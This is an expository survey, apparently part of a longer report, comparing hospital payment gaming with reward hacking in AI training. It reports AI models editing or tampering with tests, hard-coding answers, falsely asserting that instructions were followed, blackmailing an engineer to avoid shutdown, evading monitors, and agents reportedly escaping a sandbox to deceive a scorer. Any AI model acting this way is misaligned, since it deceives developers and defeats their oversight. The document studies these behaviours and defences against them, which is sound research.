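As the hospital evidence indicated, a correction was fragile if it relied on something the scored party controls. The evidence gave no reason to expect that a correction would lengthen the answers.

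### Who runs the tests

A hospital's own staff decide whether an infection counts against it. A coding agent can be in a similar position if its working folder contains the tests that will score it. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) deliberately gave a model permission to edit the tests during training, and the model learned to replace the checks with lines that printed a success message. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), training prompts that pointed to a similar loophole led two models to use it almost every time. When the researchers removed the hint from the prompts after training, the cheating nearly disappeared.

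*ImpossibleBench* (2025) is the clearest experiment on who should control the record. Its tasks have tests that contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The study varied the agent's access to those tests and measured its performance on the ordinary version of the tasks.

Hiding the tests from agents cut cheating to nearly zero but also lowered performance on the ordinary tasks. Agents probably need the tests to find their own mistakes, as a hospital needs its infection data to improve care. Letting agents read the tests but not change them stopped the tampering, and ordinary performance recovered. This worked especially well with Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests. Agents could still cheat in other ways, such as writing code that recognizes a particular test and returns the expected answer.

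A developer can catch some of those tricks by hiding a few tests from the agent. *EvilGenie* (2025) removes a random 30 percent of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent. A program that hard-codes the visible answers should fail the hidden tests. A program with an ordinary bug may also fail them, so a gap between the visible and hidden results is a reason to read the code but doesn't prove cheating.

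These results are what the hospital lesson would lead us to expect, and they are better evidence for it than the hospital data. Bastani and colleagues, studying infection reporting, had to compare states that differed in many other ways, whereas *ImpossibleBench* changed only the models' access to the tests.

Keeping a check out of a model's reach can be difficult. *From Rebound to Remedy* notes that restricting permissions is generally simpler than its own remedy, which intervenes in the model's internal workings. But MiMo's developers report many routes to leaked solutions that they had not seen during training and that their cleanup had not covered. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped the offline environment meant to contain them. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to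 deceive the automatic scorer.

### Bounded rewards and partial credit

Developers can also leave the score alone and change how much each extra point is worth. Fu and colleagues compared an answer's score with the score of a reference answer and passed the difference through an S-shaped curve:

reward = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score − reference score))

The reward can never exceed 1. An answer that ties with the reference gets 0.5, and one that leads by 2 points gets 0.88. Increasing the lead from 4 points to 6 adds only 0.016, so raising an already high score adds almost nothing to the reward. Fu and colleagues expected flaws in the reward model to matter most at those high scores.

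| How the reward used the score | Answers preferred to the starting model's |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% |
| Clipped to a band around the running average | 0.0% |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| S-shaped curve | 70.8% |

A limit is not enough by itself. Clipping imposes one and still failed, perhaps because its ceiling follows the running average and so rises with the scores.

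The S-shaped curve mainly kept the model's quality high for longer during training, which gave the developer more time to stop before quality fell. It did little to raise peak quality. With another base model, Qwen3-4B, training on the unchanged score caused no collapse, and the curve helped less. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to steadier training, which has no counterpart in hospitals.

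The hospital evidence only partly predicted that the S-shaped curve would reduce reward hacking. It suggested that a smooth payment scale would not stop providers from altering records, but that small stakes might. The curve is smooth, but it also shrinks the stakes at high scores. In Fu's other experiments, a fixed ceiling on the reward and a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model also reduced reward hacking, which suggests that the smaller stakes matter.

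Many coding rewards are pass-or-fail, like the 95 percent waiting-time target. A program that passes nine of ten tests scores 0, whereas a pass-rate reward would give it 0.9. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model both ways. The pass-rate reward sped up early learning but did not improve final performance, and the two versions differed on only 97 training tasks.

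The faster start fits the hospital lesson, because a hospital far below a cutoff gains nothing from a small improvement. The similar final results measure ability, so they don't show whether either reward encourages more cheating. The contrast with *Agnostics* suggests that the shape of partial credit matters less than what earns it. Passing nine tests usually requires a mostly correct program, while running without an error requires almost nothing. The two studies used different models and problems, so this comparison is only suggestive.

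### Simulated hospitals

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) brought the two fields together in *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* by building a simulator in which hospital teams respond to payment rules. The teams can change how they code patients, whom they accept, whom they delay, how much effort they make and how they assign scarce resources. Researchers can change one rule and track all five responses, which no study of real hospitals has done.

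Blocking upcoding more than doubled the teams' selection of simpler patients. Larger bonuses made the performance score a worse guide to health. The correlation between score and health fell from −0.45 without bonuses to −0.84 with the largest bonus pool. It was negative even without bonuses because the score also penalizes cost and waiting. When financial and quality incentives were balanced, upcoding and rejections declined, but the teams delayed complex patients far more often than simple ones.

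These results illustrate how gaming can move from one channel to another, but they are not independent evidence that it does. The teams follow formulas from health economics, and the researchers checked that the simulator reproduced nine known patterns, including Dafny's upcoding result. The simulator's numbers also aren't calibrated to any real hospital.

Wang and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the rules, and the simulator scored each version. When the goal was profit alone, the search raised the upcoding rate from 0.76 to 0.81, so the design tool itself was reward hacking. When the goal also penalized upcoding, rejected patients and unsafe waits, the best rule set produced no upcoding, half as many rejections as the profit-seeking baseline and 75 percent of the baseline's funds. However, the best starting rule set already had no upcoding, so the search mainly reduced rejections.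 When the search started from neutral rules only, it did not find a comparable rule set.

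## Combined rewards, ensembles and rubrics in model training

AI developers often combine several scores into one reward because no single score captures everything they want from an answer. In the hospital examples, combining measures seemed to help when each had different weaknesses, but not when one trick, such as heavier diagnostic coding, raised them all. Researchers can test this in model training by training the same model again with only the rule for combining scores changed.

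### Ways to combine rewards

The most common rule is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + ... + wₖrₖ

Each r is a score, such as one for accuracy, and each w is the weight the developer gives it. A model can make up for a low score on one part with a high score on another. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. If meeting one criterion raises its score from 0.1 to 0.9, and meeting another raises its score from 0.4 to 0.6, the first adds four times as much to the reward.

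In an ensemble, the developer trains several reward models to predict the same thing, usually which answer people would prefer. The reward can be their mean, but there are two more cautious rules:

reward = lowest of r₁, ..., rₖ

reward = mean − λ × variance

The second rule lowers the reward when the reward models disagree, and λ sets by how much. The table applies each rule to invented scores from five reward models, with λ = 0.5.

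| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Bad answer that fools one | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 2.0 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Bad answer that fools all five | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Both cautious rules rank the good answer above the one that a single reward model overrates, while the plain mean does not. None of the three rules helps against the last answer, because all five reward models give it similar scores.

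A developer can also maximize one reward while holding the others above a floor, the approach in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026). A common way to do this is to maximize

r₀ + μ₁(r₁ − θ₁) + ... + μₖ(rₖ − θₖ)

where r₀ is the main reward, each θ is a floor, and each μ is a weight that the training algorithm adjusts. The weight rises while its reward is below the floor and falls toward zero while it is above. A model therefore can't keep making up for poor safety with extra helpfulness, because the weight on safety keeps growing. But the floor applies to the model's average score, so individual answers can still fall below it. The weights also adjust with a delay. Suppose safety is 0.2 below its floor for ten rounds and μ rises by 0.2 each time. If safety then settles at 0.1 above the floor, μ takes another 20 rounds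 to return to zero, and training keeps pushing for more safety than the developer wanted.

### The first experiments

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, as Gao's team had done. They trained five small reward models on the same comparisons, a quarter of which they deliberately mislabeled. A language model then wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, and the ensemble picked the one it scored highest. The gold score eventually fell when the ensemble used the plain mean, but not when it used either cautious rule. Final quality was up to about 75 percent higher than with a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules prevented the fall only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. A single reward model needed a penalty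 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion about ensembles than these results, which suggested a nearly complete solution. They used human preferences instead of a gold model's. They trained five base models that differed only in their random seeds, then built five reward models on each. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary answers. But when one reward model was used to select the answers it scored highest, others built on the same base model tended to overrate them too, while those built on different base models scored them much lower.

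Ensembles with different base models therefore worked better, but they still shared some errors. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats, and summaries became too long when the reward was for quality and too short when it was for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that using the minimum of the ensemble's scores did worse than using the mean, the median or a penalized mean. Coste got good results with the minimum, but the two studies used different tasks and preference labels, so the best rule is still unclear.

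Shared errors limit how much an ensemble can reduce error. If five reward models make independent errors of equal size, their mean has about 45 percent as much random error as one of them. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the mean has 92 percent as much, and adding more reward models can't reduce that below 89 percent. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for training. As an ensemble grows, the trained model converges on what the average reward model favors, including any bias the reward models share.

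Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, combined two different rewards instead of several versions of one. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent. Raising either reward improved a separate average of text-quality measures up to a point and then lowered it. The best stopping point for the two together differed from the points for each alone, so the team used adjustable weights to bring each reward up to its turning point but not past it. They report better results on the separate measures, but a developer has to check those measures repeatedly to find the turning points.

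### Rubrics and the reward for writing more

Much of the recent work uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. Alternatively, the model gives one overall score based on the whole rubric, which *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls implicit aggregation. Rubrics let developers train models on tasks that no automatic test can score, such as giving medical advice.

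A rubric with ten criteria still depends on the one judge that scores them all. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and measured the share that three leading models all rejected.

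| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, only implied the required point, or covered a related topic. Combining judges may therefore help less than hoped, although two judges can make the same kind of mistake on different answers. Both judges are OpenAI models, which may explain some of the similarity.

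The problem persisted with a better judge because the rubrics themselves favored longer answers. When the three leading models judged answers using the medical rubrics, they chose those of the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without the rubrics, they chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent. After training, completeness was 1.07 points higher on a seven-point scale, but factual correctness was 0.85 points lower and conciseness 2.91 points lower.

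About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9 percent rewarded being correct or leaving something out. Writing more could therefore raise scores on most of the criteria at once, as the hospital prediction suggests, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not change the rubrics to test this. Hospital payment offers a precedent for how the qualities given little weight might suffer. Kabra and colleagues mention that when PacifiCare, an American health plan, began rewarding certain procedures in 2003, several measures outside the scheme got worse.

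*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes training Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions. The model began adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the judge scoring them. A judge misled by such a claim may pass every criterion, so requiring all of them gives little protection. The team trained the judge on human ratings and added a criterion against self-evaluation. The reward was zero unless an answer met every criterion, so an answer that failed the new one earned nothing. They report that this fixed the problem.

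Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the damage from such tricks by adding a bonus to the rubric reward whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise or certain words. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight experiments, after 68 to 478 training steps. It tended to learn sooner when the feature was already more common in good answers. On a health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

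Developers can look for some of these faults before training. *MetaRubric* (2026) checks whether a judge still credits a criterion when the answer no longer contains the evidence for it, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics in advance.

### Leaving out criteria at random

If a model exploits a rubric because the same criteria earn reward at every step, changing the criteria should make the exploit harder. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) left out a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. They trained Qwen3 models of several sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, for the independent score.

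With the full rubric, the largest model's independent score on medical questions peaked at 31.2 percent and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 percent. Leaving out half of the criteria hardly changed the peak but slowed the decline. Late in training, the average independent score in medicine was 30.1 percent with half the criteria and 28.2 percent with all of them. In science, it was 57.4 and 50.4 percent. Leaving out half also reduced the share of criteria that the training judge wrongly credited, from 40.4 to 37.2 percent in medicine and from 37.3 to 29.5 percent in science, but reward hacking remained common. Leaving out 60 percent of the medical criteria did slightly worse than using them all.

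Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, so they can be used to test the prediction about shared weaknesses. When three criteria all reward a clear structure, and training leaves out each one independently half the time, the requirement disappears completely only 12.5 percent of the time. If training leaves out the three as a block, it disappears 50 percent of the time. Leaving out similar criteria together did better than leaving them out separately, in both subjects and at every model size. Yang and colleagues also tested a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the model's answers differ. Its independent score in medicine was 27.0 percent, lower than with no intervention. Each condition had only one training run, so the consistent direction across model sizes is more convincing than any single difference.

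### Grouping the criteria

Hospital payment lacks a direct test of bundling, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes close to one for AI models. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with several rewards, then measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the model's score on a health benchmark's detailed rubrics, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is its score on doctor-written criteria not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was not the training judge, scored both.

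In the grouped rewards, each group covers a stage of care, such as ruling out an emergency, and counts only if the answer meets all of its criteria:

group score = s₁ × s₂ × ... × sₘ

where each s is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. One version also rewrites each group as a single description with a "failure clause," which gives the group no credit if the answer does something harmful, such as delaying urgent care.

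| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Original criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the original rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten all-or-nothing groups | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| One rewritten all-or-nothing group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

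The weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness.

Edits to the untrained model's answers help explain why. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. The model could therefore gain more by naming extra items than it lost by omitting the most important advice. When the same criteria were grouped, naming an item no longer raised the reward. A group gives credit only if the answer meets all its criteria, so in a group of three, if the answer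 has an even chance of meeting each of the other two, meeting the third earns credit only a quarter of the time.

Two simpler remedies failed. Halving the limit on answer length shortened answers by 42 percent but left appropriateness at 27.1, and changing the criteria's weights left it at 25.3. This is unusually direct evidence that the rule for combining criteria matters. But the benefit varied by subject. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while rewriting them as groups recovered 7.5.

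No version brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level, partly because the reward still adds up the groups' scores, so a model can miss one whole group and make up for it with others. With the rewritten groups, answers still grew from 3,000 characters before training to 9,800, so the new reward reduced the padding without removing the incentive for it.

### Whether all-or-nothing beats partial credit

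The table also shows that partial credit within a group and a single overall score both did as well as all-or-nothing credit. Rewarding each criterion separately hurt appropriateness. The results are therefore evidence against a simple sum, but they don't show that a rubric has to be all-or-nothing.

He and colleagues got a more favorable result for strict scoring. On their test of instruction following, Llama 4 Maverick scored 51.4 before training, 58.1 after training with an all-or-nothing reward and 53.6 after training with a reward for the share of criteria met. But the test counts an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion, which favors the all-or-nothing reward. Partial credit also scored 8 points higher on one of the three types of task, instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation. The paper reports an average of 55.7 for a mixture of the two rewards, but the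 three scores it lists for the mixture average 52.8, so it isn't clear whether mixing them helped.

Strict rewards can also stall learning. Under GRPO, the training method described in the previous section, the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same score. Suppose an answer is rewarded only if it meets all ten criteria in a rubric, the model writes eight answers per group, and each answer has an independent 80 percent chance of meeting each criterion. Only 11 percent of answers meet all ten, and about 40 percent of groups contain no such answer. If the chance per criterion is 70 percent, the model learns nothing from about 80 percent of groups. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, putting all the criteria into one all-or-nothing group left about two-thirds of answer groups with identical rewards, and coverage was 1.5 points lower than when the criteria were split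 into several groups.

Partial credit avoids most of those ties, which is why *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) uses the share of criteria met. But *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) points out that such a score is ambiguous. With equal weights, an answer that meets the five most important of ten criteria gets the same reward as one that meets the five least important.

Judges' mistakes also add noise to a reward that requires an answer to meet every criterion. If a judge is right about each of ten criteria 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, a perfect answer passes all ten only about 60 percent of the time. With partial credit, the same answer would score 0.95 on average. Taking the lowest score in an ensemble is just as sensitive to a single mistake, as is taking the lowest score across hospital measures.

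A compromise is to be strict only about the criteria that matter most. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the reward is a weighted sum, but it drops to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, gives partial credit but withdraws it if the answer makes an error listed as a known pitfall. Being strict about a few criteria adds much less noise than being strict about all of them. If the same 95 percent accurate judge checked two essential criteria instead of ten, a perfect answer would pass about 90 percent of the time.

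## Audits and later corrections in model training

Medicare can take money back from a hospital years after paying it, but a developer can't take a reward back from a model. In training, a reward is a number that the algorithm uses to adjust the model's weights, the numerical settings that determine its behavior. Correcting that number in a log after the adjustment doesn't change the weights. If a developer discovers in March that an output rewarded in January was a cheat, the model stays the same unless the developer goes back to an earlier version or trains the model further with that output marked down.

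Each hospital tool still has a rough counterpart.

| Hospital tool | Closest counterpart in training |
|---|---|
| Spot checks of patients' charts | People or a stronger model review a sample of outputs |
| Newer cost data in the outlier formula | Developers retrain the reward model on the current model's outputs |
| Reconciliation | Raters give feedback once they know the consequences |
| Clawbacks and fines | Developers remove the reward for a cheat, or make it negative |

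### Penalties after detection

Several developers now look for cheating after the tests have run but before the algorithm updates the model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a second judge, itself a model, that examined submissions after they passed the tests, with zero reward for those it classified as cheats. *MiMo-V2.6* also describes setting the reward for confirmed cheats to zero, then recalculating the group average that GRPO compares each answer with. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) instead describes leaving confirmed cheats out of training.

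Suppose a model writes eight answers. Two pass honestly, two pass by cheating, and four fail. The table shows how strongly training pushes the model toward (plus) or away from (minus) each kind of answer.

| Treatment of cheats | Honest pass | Cheat | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Left out | +0.67 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Set to zero | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Leaving cheating answers out of training resembles a clawback without a fine, because the cheat gains nothing but training doesn't discourage it. Setting their reward to zero puts them below the group's average, which acts as a small fine. But if all eight answers in the group are cheats, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from them.

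MiMo's developers report that confirmed cheats stayed below 2 percent of attempts throughout training. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) reports an audit that confirmed four cheats in 4,352 attempts, all on the same task, with an independent second review of every suspicious case. Both figures include only the cheating that reviewers found. MiMo's developers also trained a model without their grader, and it increasingly loosened checks in the code and changed settings to suit the evaluation. But the grader also ranked honest solutions by quality, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of penalizing cheats.

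The share of cheats a check must catch depends on how often the model succeeds honestly. Suppose an uncaught cheat always passes, a caught cheat gets zero, and an honest attempt succeeds 35 percent of the time. Cheating then earns a higher average reward than honest work until the check catches 65 percent of cheats. On easier problems, where honest attempts succeed 80 percent of the time, catching 20 percent is enough. With a 4 percent audit rate like Medicare's, deterring cheating on the harder problems would require a penalty about 15 times as large as the reward for a solution. Developers can avoid this problem by having a model check every output that passes. They can then reserve slower reviews for finding new kinds of cheating, as MiMo's developers did with regular audits outside the training loop.

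Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested such penalties in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, ten times under each condition. They calculated that, on a coding task with a loophole and a checker that was right 90 percent of the time, cheating would earn 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. Adding easier problems also reduced cheating, which is consistent with this calculation.

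A checker's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it would work during training. Most runs still ended in cheating under a simple penalty from a realistic checker. Wong and colleagues compared these checkers with simulated ones whose mistakes fell at random. Random checkers with 70 or 90 percent accuracy did at least as well as realistic ones that had started out equally or more accurate. A realistic checker's mistakes follow a pattern. The kind of cheating it misses keeps its full reward while other kinds lose theirs, so training shifts the model toward the kind it misses.

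A penalty that catches only visible cheating can therefore favor hidden cheating, which makes the model harder to audit. Heavier and more frequent penalties suppressed more cheating in these experiments but were also more likely to teach the model to evade the checker. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) also found a direct penalty unreliable, since it kept cheating low in two training runs but failed in a third.

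### Cheats that become training examples

Developers often train a model on solutions written by a stronger one before they use rewards. The model is then trained to imitate any cheats they missed in those solutions. In *Countdown-Code*, researchers collected about 16,000 solutions to arithmetic puzzles from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. About 1.2 percent of these, or fewer than 200, were cheats. The filter couldn't remove them because it checked only whether a solution passed.

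The researchers trained eight models with rewards alone, and two learned to cheat. They then gave the other models the o4-mini solutions before reward training. Two of these, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, reached cheating rates of 80 to 90 percent during that training, but Llama-3.1-8B still hardly cheated. In a further experiment with the number of examples fixed at 2,000, models started cheating earlier when a larger share of the examples were cheats. Models that had learned to cheat on the puzzles also cheated on ordinary programming tests.

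A random sample of 300 of the 15,599 solutions would contain about four cheats on average, enough to reveal the problem. Removing only those four would leave about 98 percent of the cheats in the data.

### Refreshing the reward model

A reward model can go out of date, much as Medicare's cost data did. Developers train it on comparisons of the answers a language model is giving at the time, and further training then moves the language model toward answers those comparisons didn't include. Developers can collect new comparisons of the current answers and retrain the reward model.

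Newer accounts helped Medicare because they recorded costs, which hospitals can't change by raising list prices. A retrained reward model, by contrast, learns from answers produced by the model it scores. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show that retraining can then reinforce the errors it was meant to fix. This happened in their small simulations even with accurate feedback, and it was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. Such a model can't be right about every kind of answer at once, so correcting one error can create another.

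Their remedy takes into account how retraining changes an answer's score. In its simplest form,

adjusted score = new score + γ × (new score − old score)

where γ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose γ is 1 and retraining lowers an answer's score from 0.9 to 0.6. The fall suggests that the reward model had been overrating the answer, so its adjusted score is 0.3. An answer that scored 0.5 both times keeps its 0.5 and now ranks higher.

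Gauthier and colleagues tried a version of this on Llama-3.2-1B, a very small language model, over 500 rounds of training. Another model compared its answers to 817 questions with those of a model that had ordinary retraining. The corrected model won 242 comparisons and lost 201, with 374 ties. A version that also used the true preferences when choosing answers did better, winning 440 and losing 256, but a developer wouldn't normally know those preferences. Both methods in each comparison refreshed the reward model, so the experiment doesn't show whether refreshing it is better than leaving it alone.

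### Feedback after the consequences

Medicare reconciles an outlier payment once it has the right cost figures, but people usually rate AI answers before anyone knows how the advice turned out. Training can therefore reward a model for sounding more encouraging than the facts allow.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of delaying ratings. They trained a chatbot to advise shoppers who couldn't see a product's features. One version learned from ratings that a simulated shopper gave right after the conversation. The other learned from ratings the shopper gave after a language model had simulated what followed their decision, such as whether the product met their needs. The chatbot could not improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating, because the simulation did not rely on what the chatbot had said.

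The team then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other. A purchase that missed the shopper's stated requirement scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and a purchase that met the requirement scored up to 1, depending on the price.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
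| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why immediate ratings are a poor guide. People liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought. In one of the team's examples, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings said two products had the 8K resolution a customer needed, when neither did.

This is good evidence that waiting for consequences helps when they are quick to check and easy to simulate. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that more complicated situations would need a more adaptable simulation. In their study of shoppers, people who decided not to buy also learned nothing further, so anyone a chatbot had talked out of a good purchase would have had no reason to lower their rating.

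### Keeping the audit out of training

Announced checks distorted English waiting-time figures, and developers can produce a similar distortion by training a model on cases that resemble the test.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an effort at Anthropic to correct a model's behavior through further training. On three tests using fictional dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly in 22 percent of runs, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. After the team trained it on about 10,000 similar cases in which an AI behaved well, the rate fell to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much data it reached about 1 percent.

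Separate audits that were not part of the training did not show this improvement. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training makes misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included similar cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5, although the two models also differ in other ways.

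A different kind of training did carry over. The team wrote conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. Although these looked little like the tests, they lowered the rate about as much as the largest set of test-like cases did, with one twenty-eighth of the data. They also improved the results of a broader audit. The team doesn't claim that this would stop a model from learning to cheat if training rewarded it.

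A developer therefore needs some tests that never influence training. This rule is stricter than hiding test cases from a coding agent while it works. Even if the model never sees a test, the developer can end up training the model for that test by repeatedly choosing whichever data improve the model's score.

### When learned cheating spreads to other behavior

Learning to cheat on code can also change how a model behaves outside coding. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with faulty tests and gave it hints about how to pass them anyway. The models that learned to cheat did so almost every time by the end of training. They also did worse on tests of general misconduct, such as whether a model would frame a colleague for a financial violation to expand its own role. Models that never learned to cheat showed no such change.

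One remedy, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that it may pass the tests by any means in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but cheating no longer breaks a rule. In these experiments, its misconduct scores stayed close to those of models that never cheated. A hospital payer could not fix a loophole by allowing it, because the payer would keep losing money. The approach makes more sense in model training, where rewards cost the developer nothing, although it doesn't stop the original cheating.

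Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model in advance that reward hacking is a useful way to find flaws, using about 56,000 synthetic documents. Afterward the model spoke favorably of reward hacking, even when challenged, so an auditor who only interviewed it would have concluded that the documents had worked. But once the model had learned to cheat, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, higher than in any of the five runs without the documents (0.25 to 0.36).

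The evidence for inoculation prompting is encouraging but mixed. Jose and Stastny cite one earlier study that found the same protection and another that found no measurable benefit. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) adds that common remedies can leave this kind of misconduct to appear only when the context contains certain triggers, so a model could pass ordinary tests and still misbehave elsewhere.

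### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up cheating from one another without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test and were told not to cheat to pass it. In most experiments, they could read a shared record of their teammates' work.

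Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 94 percent of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. In another experiment, the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate, which lowered the cheating rate only from 96 to 68 percent. In a third, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 also cheated.

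Vaid concludes that rejection offers little protection. That may be slightly too strong, since 34 percent is far below 94 percent, although the two figures come from different experiments. But 34 percent is also far above the rate for agents working alone. Every correct solution failed the faulty test, so the other agents could learn a method that worked from a teammate's cheat, regardless of how it was labeled. A hospital clawback has the same weakness if it recovers the money but leaves other hospitals with a description of the scheme.

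When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team's chat, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record hadn't yet labeled the cheat, but 82 percent did if it had already marked the cheat as accepted. This supports running hidden tests before marking any work as accepted. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record might help more than labeling them, but nobody has tested that.

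The habit also carried over to new problems. In the same conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat then cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Using a fresh agent therefore removed most of the effect, which couldn't have happened if the cheating had been trained into the weights. The results also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time.

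### Which audit lessons depend on fear of loss

A fine can deter a hospital before it has ever cheated, because its managers can work out in advance what they might lose. A penalty in training works only after the model has cheated and been caught often enough to change its weights. Rare checks with heavy penalties are therefore poorly suited to training. If one output in a thousand is a cheat and auditors read 4 percent of outputs, the model is penalized, on average, once in 25,000 outputs.

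A model can still respond to threatened penalties in its instructions after training ends. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked twelve models to choose a supplier. An environmental rule required a certified one, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. Gemini 3 Flash followed the rule every time when the instructions mentioned no penalty, but only 34 percent of the time when they said that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. The fine equaled the saving, so any chance of escaping an audit made the violation cheaper on average. When the instructions described a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, the model again followed the rule every time. Five other models always followed the rule, with or without the $2,400 fine.

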